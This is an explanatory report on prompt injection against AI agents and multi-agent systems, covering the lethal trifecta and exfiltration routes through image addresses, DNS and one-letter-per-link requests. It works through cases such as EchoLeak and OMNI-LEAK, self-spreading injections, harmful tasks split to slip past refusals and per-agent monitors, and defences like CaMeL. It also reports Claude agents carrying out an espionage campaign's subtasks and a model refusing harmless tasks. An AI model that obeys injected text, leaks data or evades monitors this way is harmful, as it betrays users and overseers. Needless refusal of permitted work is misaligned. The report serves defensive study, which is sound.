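In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because the harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page into one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where an email starts and ends, but the model still has to judge how much weight to give them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) and *The Hidden Cost of Prompt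 Injection Defense* (2026) both trace the problem to this mixing of instructions and data.

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate commands from data inside a language model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

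People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its developer's rules. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker doesn't need to target anyone in particular. As Anthropic points out in the system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it.

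### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison's lethal trifecta, published in June 2025, lists what an agent needs before an attacker can use it to steal data.

| Condition | What it means | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent can read something the attacker can't | There is nothing to steal |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Text or images that the attacker controls can reach the model | The attacker can't instruct the agent |
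| External communication | The agent can make information reach a place where the attacker can see it | The data never gets out |

Suppose the purchasing firm used one agent instead of three. A supplier could email that agent an instruction to look up what a rival charges and send back the answer. This theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send information out, so removing any one of these conditions stops it, however easily the model is misled. But it is hard to know whether a condition is really absent.

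### Deciding whether a condition is met

External communication is the hardest condition to rule out, because an agent can send data without a tool for sending messages. If a chat window displays images, the user's browser requests each one from the server named in the image's address. An agent can put private data, such as a contract price, in that address, and whoever runs the server will see it. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

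Even an email to the agent's own user can leak private data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside servers, so a user who opened one could unknowingly send an attacker working download links for private files.

Salesforce's Agentforce, whose agents handle customer records, has had flaws that could leak data through two channels. In September 2025, researchers showed that its agents could send data in image addresses, because Salesforce's list of trusted sites still included an expired domain that anyone could register. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agents from producing links to untrusted sites. A year later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*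 that injected instructions could get customer data out through DNS, the system that converts website names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup can pass the website name to a server that the attacker runs, so the name can carry data even if the agent never opens the site.

An agent has an outward channel if an outsider can observe anything that would change when the private data changes. A designer therefore needs to check more than whether the agent can send messages.

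Private sources can also contain untrusted content. The security firm General Analysis considered a developer who asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets in a company's private database, run on Supabase. Customers write the tickets, so one of them could include an instruction to copy secret access keys from another table into the ticket, where the customer would see them. Giving the agent read-only access to the database would prevent this leak, but not leaks through any other channels the agent might have. Whether a document is trusted should depend on who could have written any part of it, not on who may read it. Even the purchasing firm's own contracts may count as untrusted, since suppliers probably drafted some of the clauses.

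### Stealing data and causing damage

An agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays invoices, but can't send messages or open private files, doesn't meet Willison's definition. A forged invoice could still get it to pay an attacker. An attacker could likewise get an agent that can only delete files to destroy a month's work. Untrusted text and the power to do something harmful are enough for either attack, even without private data.

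Payments can also carry data. If the agent had access to contracts, it could write a rival's price in the reference field of a payment to the attacker. Deleting a file is a weaker way to leak data, because it reveals something only if an outsider can see that the file is gone.

Some versions of the trifecta replace external communication with any outside action. Anthropic's system card treats any agent as exposed if it can read private data and act for the user, and Meta's Rule of Two counts changing things as well as communicating. Unlike Willison's version, these cover an agent that can read and delete contracts. But a test that requires private data still misses an agent that only pays invoices. A clearer approach is to check for data theft using all three of Willison's conditions, and for other harm using only untrusted text and the ability to take a harmful action.

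The same safeguard may also work better against unauthorised actions than against data leaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, where the difficulty came from ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions rather than injected text. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for approval cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%.

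### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. The attack, EchoLeak, started with an email from outside the company. The email covered several common topics, such as taking leave, so that Copilot would probably retrieve it when an employee asked an ordinary question. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

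Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but Aim Labs wrote the email as if to a human reader and never mentioned AI. The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context, which could include internal documents and earlier messages, and put it in the address of an image.

Microsoft also filtered outside links and images, but the filters missed a less common way of writing them. Finally, the browser could load images only from permitted sites, but one permitted address, which belonged to Microsoft Teams, forwarded requests to other sites. The browser's request therefore reached the attacker's server with the data inside it. The email also got Copilot to leave that message out of the sources it cited.

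Microsoft had released a fix by June 2025. Attacks on Copilot have continued. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, together called ReLeak.

### Claude's web tool in 2026

Claude's chat app can remember details from a user's past conversations and open web pages. To stop an attacker from getting Claude to add those details to a web address, Anthropic blocked Claude from opening any address it had composed itself. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened.

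Ayush Paul found a way to steal data using only permitted addresses, by building a website that showed one page to Claude and a harmless one to everyone else. Claude's page contained instructions for AI assistants to identify their user by following links one letter at a time. Claude read the page, drew on its memories and opened the link for each letter in turn. The site's logs then spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

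A list of permitted addresses can't stop an agent from leaking private data if an attacker controls several of them, because the agent's choice of address carries information. With 26 such addresses, each request can reveal up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. If each address stands for a letter, an agent can leak an eight-letter name in eight requests.

By mid-July 2026, Anthropic had fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had opened. The company said it had already found the problem internally.

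### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Only 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, but every model was vulnerable to some of them.

Gray Swan has since turned the attacks that worked on several models into a benchmark. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported these chances that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed:

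| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The comparison is approximate because the two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic put most other developers' models between 24% and 53%. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

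These scores depend heavily on how new the attacks are. Opus 5's rate on the benchmark was 2.0% when it came out, according to The Decoder. The later figure of 4.8% is for the same model, and the 670 attacks Anthropic had added by then probably explain most of the rise.

Attackers that can practise do much better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40. On the fixed benchmark, the attack success rate against the same model in coding was 0.3% within 15 attempts. The automated attacker succeeded against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7 of the 40 scenarios, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. A real attacker could rarely practise on its exact target or try 200 times unnoticed, but resisting human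 testers still isn't enough. OpenAI found that its own automated attacker beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Most documented attacks on real products are still demonstrations by researchers. That may change. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target agents.

### Whether filters are good enough

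Many companies sell filters that they say catch about 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 14 times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand inboxes would get through to about 50.

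*The Economist* argued in 2025 that AI developers should use layers of imperfect protection, much as Victorian engineers built with strength to spare because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. If every email has to pass two independent filters that each stop 95% of attacks, only 0.25% of attacks get through. For 1,000 attacks, at £1,000 per theft, the expected loss falls from £50,000 with one filter to £2,500 with two.

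Willison replies that this approach doesn't suit security, because an attacker will find whatever gets through. Weak iron is a different problem because no one is searching for the beam that will fail. EchoLeak supports Willison's point, since Aim Labs found a separate way past each of Microsoft's protections.

In Anthropic's coding tests, probes that scan incoming text for injected instructions cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%. The probes were much less effective against a persistent attacker, as the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18.

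Retrying still helps attackers less than it would if every attempt were independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a desktop agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With independent attempts, eight would have been enough to reach the higher rate. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others, even with repeated attempts.

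Filters can also greatly reduce the average success rate of attacks. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards cut the success rate against a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 unsuccessful attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode that scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. Asking people to approve each action seems a poor alternative. When Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid developers, only 13.6% refused it, while the automatic mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

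Willison wants independent confirmation of the Claude Code result and doubts that any filter could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's own instructions call for it. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made attacks much harder. Even after 6,000 failed attempts, though, he advises against using agents where one successful attack could do irreversible damage. Statistically, 6,000 failures put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for attacks like those already tried.

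The purchasing firm's choice depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. The firm can return an unwanted £50 order of paper, so a filter that makes such orders rare may be enough. But leaking a contract is irreversible, so any agent that handles contracts should lack at least one of Willison's three conditions, with the filter as extra protection.

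## How the dangerous combination forms and spreads across agents

At the purchasing firm, no agent's own tools meet all three of Willison's conditions. But the agents share a board, so as a group they can leak a contract that no single agent could.

Suppose a supplier emails the firm to offer a discount that applies only if the order states the price the firm pays now. At 9:00, Reader posts this condition as one of the terms of the offer. At 9:30, Records adds the price from the firm's contract with a rival supplier, since its job is to supply contract details. At 10:00, Buyer sends the supplier an order that includes the rival's price. Each agent has done something close to its normal job.

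### Drawing the arrows

A designer can look for such combinations by drawing an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second reads something the first can write. *MESA* (2026) uses such a diagram for messages between agents, but for security the arrows also have to cover boards, files and memory. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) lists seven channels through which data can leave an agent: messages, shared memory, requests to tools, the tools' results, logs, files and the final answer to the user. If one agent reads another's error logs, the diagram needs an arrow between them even if they never exchange a message.

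The number of arrows grows quickly as more agents share a board. When n agents can all read and write to one board, each can affect every other, so there are n(n − 1) arrows. The purchasing firm's board, shared by three agents, creates six. The forum that 45 agents shared in Anthropic's vulnerability search created 1,980.

### A condition that every injected leak meets

The order that Buyer sent leaked information from the rival's contract, so it must have depended on that contract. It must also have depended on the supplier's email, because the injection in that email caused the leak. Data and influence can pass between agents only along arrows. There must therefore be a path to Buyer from an agent that reads private data, and a path from an agent that reads untrusted text.

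In any group of agents, injected text can cause a leak only if information can flow to the same outward-acting agent both from an agent that reads untrusted text and from an agent that reads private data. The information may pass through several other agents on the way. In the simplest case it passes through none, because a single agent has the whole lethal trifecta.

The injection doesn't have to reach the agent that holds the private data. If Records posts the remaining budget every morning anyway, a supplier that wants to know the budget only has to influence Buyer. The firm therefore meets the condition under several arrangements:

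| Who reads whose output | Agents where the paths meet | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| All three share a board | Buyer and Reader | Yes |
| Records reads Reader's output, and Buyer reads Records' | Buyer | Yes |
| Buyer reads the output of both, and they read nobody's | Buyer | Yes |
| Buyer reads Records' output, and nobody reads Reader's | None | No |
| Buyer reads Reader's output, and nobody reads Records' | None | No |

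Reader appears in the first row because it can open websites and can leak data through the web addresses it chooses, as with Claude's web tool. With a shared board, Reader sees suppliers' emails as well as whatever Records posts, so it could leak a contract price without Buyer's help.

The fourth row is safe only if Records reads nothing that an outsider wrote. If the contracts contain text that suppliers wrote, the arrow from Records to Buyer is enough to meet the condition.

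The last row prevents leaks of the contracts but not other harm. A forged invoice can cause harm through a single path, from an agent that reads untrusted text to an agent that can pay. The amount of harm depends on what the paying agent is allowed to do. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, says more generally that designers have to ask what an attacker could do through each agent, as well as which agents the attacker could reach.

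A drawing that leaves out an arrow can make an unsafe group look safe. Even a channel that carries very little, such as a flag that marks an email as urgent, belongs in the drawing. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that untrusted text can change an agent's decision even if none of it is copied, and that it can take effect in a later session through memory. The drawing will also miss channels that agents create for themselves, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack.

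### Why a path doesn't always cause a leak

Meeting the condition makes a leak possible but not certain. An agent along the path may refuse the instruction or leave it out of its summary, or Buyer may read the board before Records has posted. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system succeeded 31.2% of the time on average, and changes to the system's design cut this to 4.2%.

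*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested one path in detail. A coordinating agent passed employees' questions to a database agent and could ask a third agent to send emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when a user with the right permission asked a question.

The attacker couldn't open the private table but could write to a text field in the public table. An injection there had no effect until a permitted user asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in. The database agent then read the injection, fetched the social security numbers and got the coordinator to have them emailed to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed, because the user whose question triggered the attack was allowed to see the data.

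Five models each faced 3,000 attempts. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers once in every four to nine attempts, depending on the database and on whether the attacker knew its structure. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them once in 3,000 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The arrows were the same in every case, so a designer can't judge how likely a leak is from the drawing alone.

Claude Sonnet 4's resistance to the injection depended on how the data would leave. In a version without the email agent, the injection asked for the private data to be copied into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 never copied the data when users questioned the database agent directly, but with a coordinator in between, it did so about once in 78 to 500 attempts. GPT-4.1 also leaked more often with the coordinator, at roughly three to five times the rate without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less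 often.

One resistant agent may not be enough to protect a path. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the team leaked the data once in every 6 to 16 attempts. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the injected instruction, so the text that reached Claude showed no sign of an attack. When the models were swapped, leaks were much rarer, and four of the six versions had none. This suggests that the model most resistant to injected instructions should run the agent that reads the untrusted text.

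### Leaks without an attacker

Private data often spreads through a group during ordinary work, which makes attacks easier. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios in which one agent was allowed to know something sensitive and others weren't. When they changed the number of agents and how they were connected, the share of cases in which the information reached a newly added agent rose from 0% to 52.2%, with no attacker involved.

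The 0% is true by definition, because the smallest team had no added agents. The 52.2% is more informative, because it shows that agents readily pass on information that their colleagues have no permission to see. The connections aren't the only cause of leakage, since it varied 150-fold between software frameworks even when the arrangement of agents was held fixed.

*AgentLeak* (2026) warns that the usual filtering software screens what enters and leaves the group but not what agents tell one another. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that the same study found internal messages and shared memory exposed private data at 2.1 times the rate of final answers to the user, and that checking only those answers would have missed 41.7% of violations.

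### Injections that spread themselves

An injection needs to reach only one agent that can act outside the system to cause a leak. Some injections also include an instruction for each agent to pass them on, so a single email can affect agents far from the one that read it. Lee and Tiwari introduced this attack in 2024 as "prompt infection". It exploits agents' trust in one another's messages.

Whether such an injection keeps spreading depends on how many new messages each message produces on average:

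onward spread = readers per message × chance that each reader acts on it × onward messages per affected reader.

Suppose each message has 10 readers, each reader has a 30% chance of acting on it, and each reader who does sends 0.5 onward messages on average. The onward spread is 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the number of messages grows by half each round and would reach about 58 in the tenth round after the first message. With five readers, the onward spread is 0.75 and the injection dies out after an average of four messages, including the first.

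In this example, the tipping point is between six and seven readers. A firm that adds agents to a board could therefore turn a harmless injection into one that spreads, without changing the model or its instructions.

These are averages, so luck matters early on. If each affected reader sends at most one message, an injection with an onward spread of 1.5 still has about a 37% chance of dying out. An attacker who sends three separate injections has about a 95% chance that at least one will keep spreading. Growth eventually slows as fewer unaffected agents remain.

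### How far injections spread in experiments

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, created messages designed to spread by having a language model repeatedly rewrite them and keeping the versions that spread best. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Each message contained instructions to take an action, such as deleting files or running an unknown script, and to pass the message on.

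Affected agents passed the message on in about half of their meetings. At that rate, the message would spread if each agent met more than two others. The experiment also showed what changes each part of the formula.

Agents that saved the message in a file that the harness adds to every prompt passed it on 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never brought it up again. Agents with work to do also spread it less, often because they got distracted.

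Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the self-spreading messages, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves stopped the messages almost completely, even after attempts to develop new ones that would get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded affected agents to remove the message from their files.

In a separate experiment with six coding agents, the messages promoted ideologies instead of actions. These messages spread much less when the first affected agent could contact only one other agent instead of all five.

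The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, where their method failed to produce a message that spread on its own. Agents were more suspicious of posts on a social network, and unrelated posts diluted the message. On the real site, the researchers found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence that any had been very successful. They call the risk "real but currently limited", and Anderson takes their results to mean that this kind of spread is easy to mitigate for now.

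That conclusion is reasonable for messages that agents can recognise, though Anderson suggests the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in real groups. The researchers used a simple method to create their messages, so a determined attacker might do better.

A warning may be less useful if nothing in the messages looks suspicious. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) set up a chain of six agents running a small Qwen model. They told the first agent to love a number, such as 613, that happens to make the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The agents then talked about the number without mentioning lions. The first agent named the lion 20 times as often as after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth named it twice as often, averaged over ten such numbers.

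Filters for harmful content would block nothing in these conversations. But the effect faded along the chain, and by the sixth agent it was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested. In a three-agent test of truthfulness, numbers chosen to make the model more or less truthful changed the last agent's average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers also had to write the first agent's instructions themselves, which an outsider sending an email couldn't do. The experiment shows that influence can pass unnoticed between agents, but it is far from a practical attack.

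### How a group's arrangement changes what it refuses

Agents can stop an attack by refusing to take part, but dividing the work among them may make them less likely to notice that anything is wrong. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to lone agents and to teams. They tested 13 arrangements in three settings: web browsing, coding and operating a desktop computer. They used six models in the browser tests and fewer in the others.

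Three of the arrangements had four specialists each. In a star, a coordinator gives every specialist its instructions. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents talk to one another without a coordinator. GPT-4o completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
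| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous arrangement in the browser but the safest of the three teams for code. Hagag and colleagues think the difference depends on how much of the request each agent can see. In the browser, a specialist in the star might receive only an instruction to click a button, which looks the same whether or not the purpose is harmful. Agents in the mesh could see the whole request and refused 78% of tasks at the planning stage, compared with 45% in the star.

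For code, the chain ran from design to coding, review and testing. A harmful request could look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the second agent, and agents in the chain refused only 8% of tasks at the planning stage. Agents in the star refused 26% while planning and another 32% after the specialists had started work. Perhaps code reveals more about its purpose than a click does.

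This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every result. Agents in the mesh could also see the whole request when they wrote code, yet they completed over twice as many harmful tasks as the lone agent. The desktop results are also weak evidence, since the lone agent completed only two harmful tasks and the riskiest team only seven.

The choice of model can matter more than how the agents are arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks under any arrangement. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the harmful browser tasks when working alone and 40% when a coordinator worked with two specialists. GPT-4o went from 10% to 38% with the same change. Its success on ordinary tasks also rose slightly, from 92.9% to 95.2%, so a firm that tested only ordinary tasks would have preferred the team, even though it completed more of the harmful ones.

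Sharing memory didn't reliably reduce harm either. When coding agents running GPT-4o could see everything the others had done, the share of harmful tasks completed rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star network but fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh network.

All the harmful requests came from the user, so the study doesn't show which arrangement best resists injected text. Defending against malicious users may conflict with defending against injected text. Letting every agent see the whole task can help them recognise a malicious user, but it also creates more connections through which an outsider's instructions can spread.

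### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Attackers can divide a task so that no agent sees enough of it to refuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking group that had Claude break its work into subtasks that looked harmless, which other Claude agents then carried out. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group, which Anthropic said was backed by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work.

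This is hard to prevent by training each agent to refuse more, because many steps in a break-in are also part of legitimate security work. An agent that refused them all would be useless to people who defend computer networks. Anderson notes that newer Claude models have classifiers that try to block every request in the most dangerous fields, but the same method of misuse may still work in other fields. Models that anyone can download are more vulnerable because they rely on refusals alone.

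Watching each agent separately has the same weakness. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that followed one agent at a time failed to catch tasks divided among several agents. A monitor has to cover all the parts together, and even that may fail if the attacker spreads them across several accounts or companies.

The purchasing firm's suppliers have less control than the hackers did because they can't give the agents tasks directly, but a supplier could still split a request across several emails. It might ask in one when the firm's paper contract ends, in another how many suppliers are quoting, and in a third what delivery times the firm gets now. Each is a normal sales question, so a filter that checks one email at a time would probably let all three through. The supplier could then combine the answers to work out when to make an offer and how little it needs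 to improve on the firm's current terms.

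## Designs that break the combination, and what they cost

The purchasing firm can arrange its environment so that a misled agent has no way to send out what the supplier wants, rather than relying on filters to catch such requests. These designs stop most attacks in tests, but they also prevent agents from doing some legitimate work.

### Refusing whatever nobody has granted

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information in computers, including fail-safe defaults, where a system refuses access unless someone has granted it, and least privilege, where each program gets only the access its task needs. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply these principles to agents, along with complete mediation, where every action must pass a software check.

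The purchasing firm's board breaks the first two principles. All three agents can read every post simply because nobody restricted them.

A simple way to apply least privilege is to have a model read the user's request and choose the necessary tools before the agent starts. The agent then has no other tools, whatever it reads later. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares this tool filter with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injections in the text that agents read. The figures are for 76 tasks and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

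| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that looks for injections | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier and the tool filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but the classifier also stopped a lot of ordinary work. The filter can't block an attack that uses a tool the task needs. For example, if the user asks for a reply to an email, the agent keeps the tool for sending email, and an attack can use it too.

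### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

These scores come from a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let attackers study a defence and keep improving their text until it worked. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

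One automated method had a language model propose many versions of an attack, score them and rewrite the best ones. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two simple defences, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request. The automated attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against both. People in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

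All 12 defences work on the model or on the text it reads. A rule in ordinary software should be harder to beat, because an attacker who persuades the model still hasn't changed the rule. But such rules have had much less testing of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. With a small Qwen model on AgentDojo, Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but they used one handwritten attack and a weak model, so a better attacker might succeed much more often.

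### Meta's Rule of Two

A designer can also apply least privilege by choosing which abilities an agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

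Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam email containing an instruction to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Without A, the assistant reads only email from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches it. Without B, it works in a test environment that contains no private data. Without C, it can send email only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it is sent. All three versions stop the attack, but only the last can still summarise a real inbox that includes email from strangers.

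An agent can also change from one pair to another during a session. For instance, it could research paper prices on the web, then permanently lose its outside access before it opens the firm's contracts. An injection from the web would still be in its context but couldn't get the contracts out. Starting a new session also helps, if the agent's memory doesn't bring back the injected text.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available, partly because it covers harmful actions as well as theft. Willison then updated the article to object that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", although an agent with those two properties can still do harm, such as by paying a forged invoice. One of the rule's authors agreed, said that Meta had corrected the diagram, and described the rule as a minimum that prevents the worst results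 of prompt injection, rather than as sufficient security.

That reply makes the rule's purpose clear, but a firm still needs a separate limit on what an agent with A and C can do. Meta gives examples of the rule but no benchmark results, so a firm has to work out for itself what it would lose by following the rule.

In a group, the designer also has to count what each agent receives from the others. The shared board gives Buyer all three properties.

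### A planner that never reads the email

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides what to do, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can direct the quarantined model's output to a tool without reading it.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. Willison welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of today's paper quotes, to go to a colleague called Julie:

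1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program that fetches the emails, summarises them and sends the result to Julie.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the emails where the privileged model can't see them.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the firm's policy lets Julie see it.

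An injected instruction to copy in a rival can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it before the interpreter fetched any email. The injection can still make the summary false. If the program includes a condition, such as ordering when the price is below £4, a supplier can also determine the outcome by setting the price.

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who collected these figures, also report that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

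### How protected agents can still mislead each other

CaMeL protects one agent from what it reads, but agents also give one another instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, to summarise job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a coordinator summarised the results, and a third agent sent the message.

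The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents followed their original programs. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the injection, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the injection and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

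Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If agents can pass a tool's results into other agents' instructions, and at least one tool returns untrusted text, then some ordinary request will let that text determine another agent's actions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model sees the instructions, which can't contain anything that came from a tool, but never sees the data.

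They tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents. They ran each model through 949 attacks and, separately, 97 tasks without an attack.

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, separate CaMeLs | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
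| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Separate CaMeLs had already cut successful attacks to 0.5% or less for every model. The remaining attacks all crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example, and multi-CaMeL stopped them.

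Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models, which is generous. GPT-5.5 completed 84 tasks without CaMeL and 64 with it. It had already resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this benchmark it lost 20 tasks with no measured gain in security. Any gain would have to come from attacks that the benchmark lacks, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that such attacks exist. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test, which makes its loss harder to judge. On the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

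Multi-CaMeL also assumes that the agents form a hierarchy in which each takes instructions from one superior. It doesn't yet cover agents that share a board, such as the purchasing firm's.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Most of the tasks that CaMeL failed required an agent to read something before it could know the next step. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. They therefore wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require agents to change their plans partway through. These tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

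*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that does nothing is always safe from injection. The paper also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks, so some of the failure may come from missing policies. The tool filter also lost much of its usefulness, because it too relies on a choice made at the start. Progent did badly because it is hard to write accurate permissions for a large set of tools.

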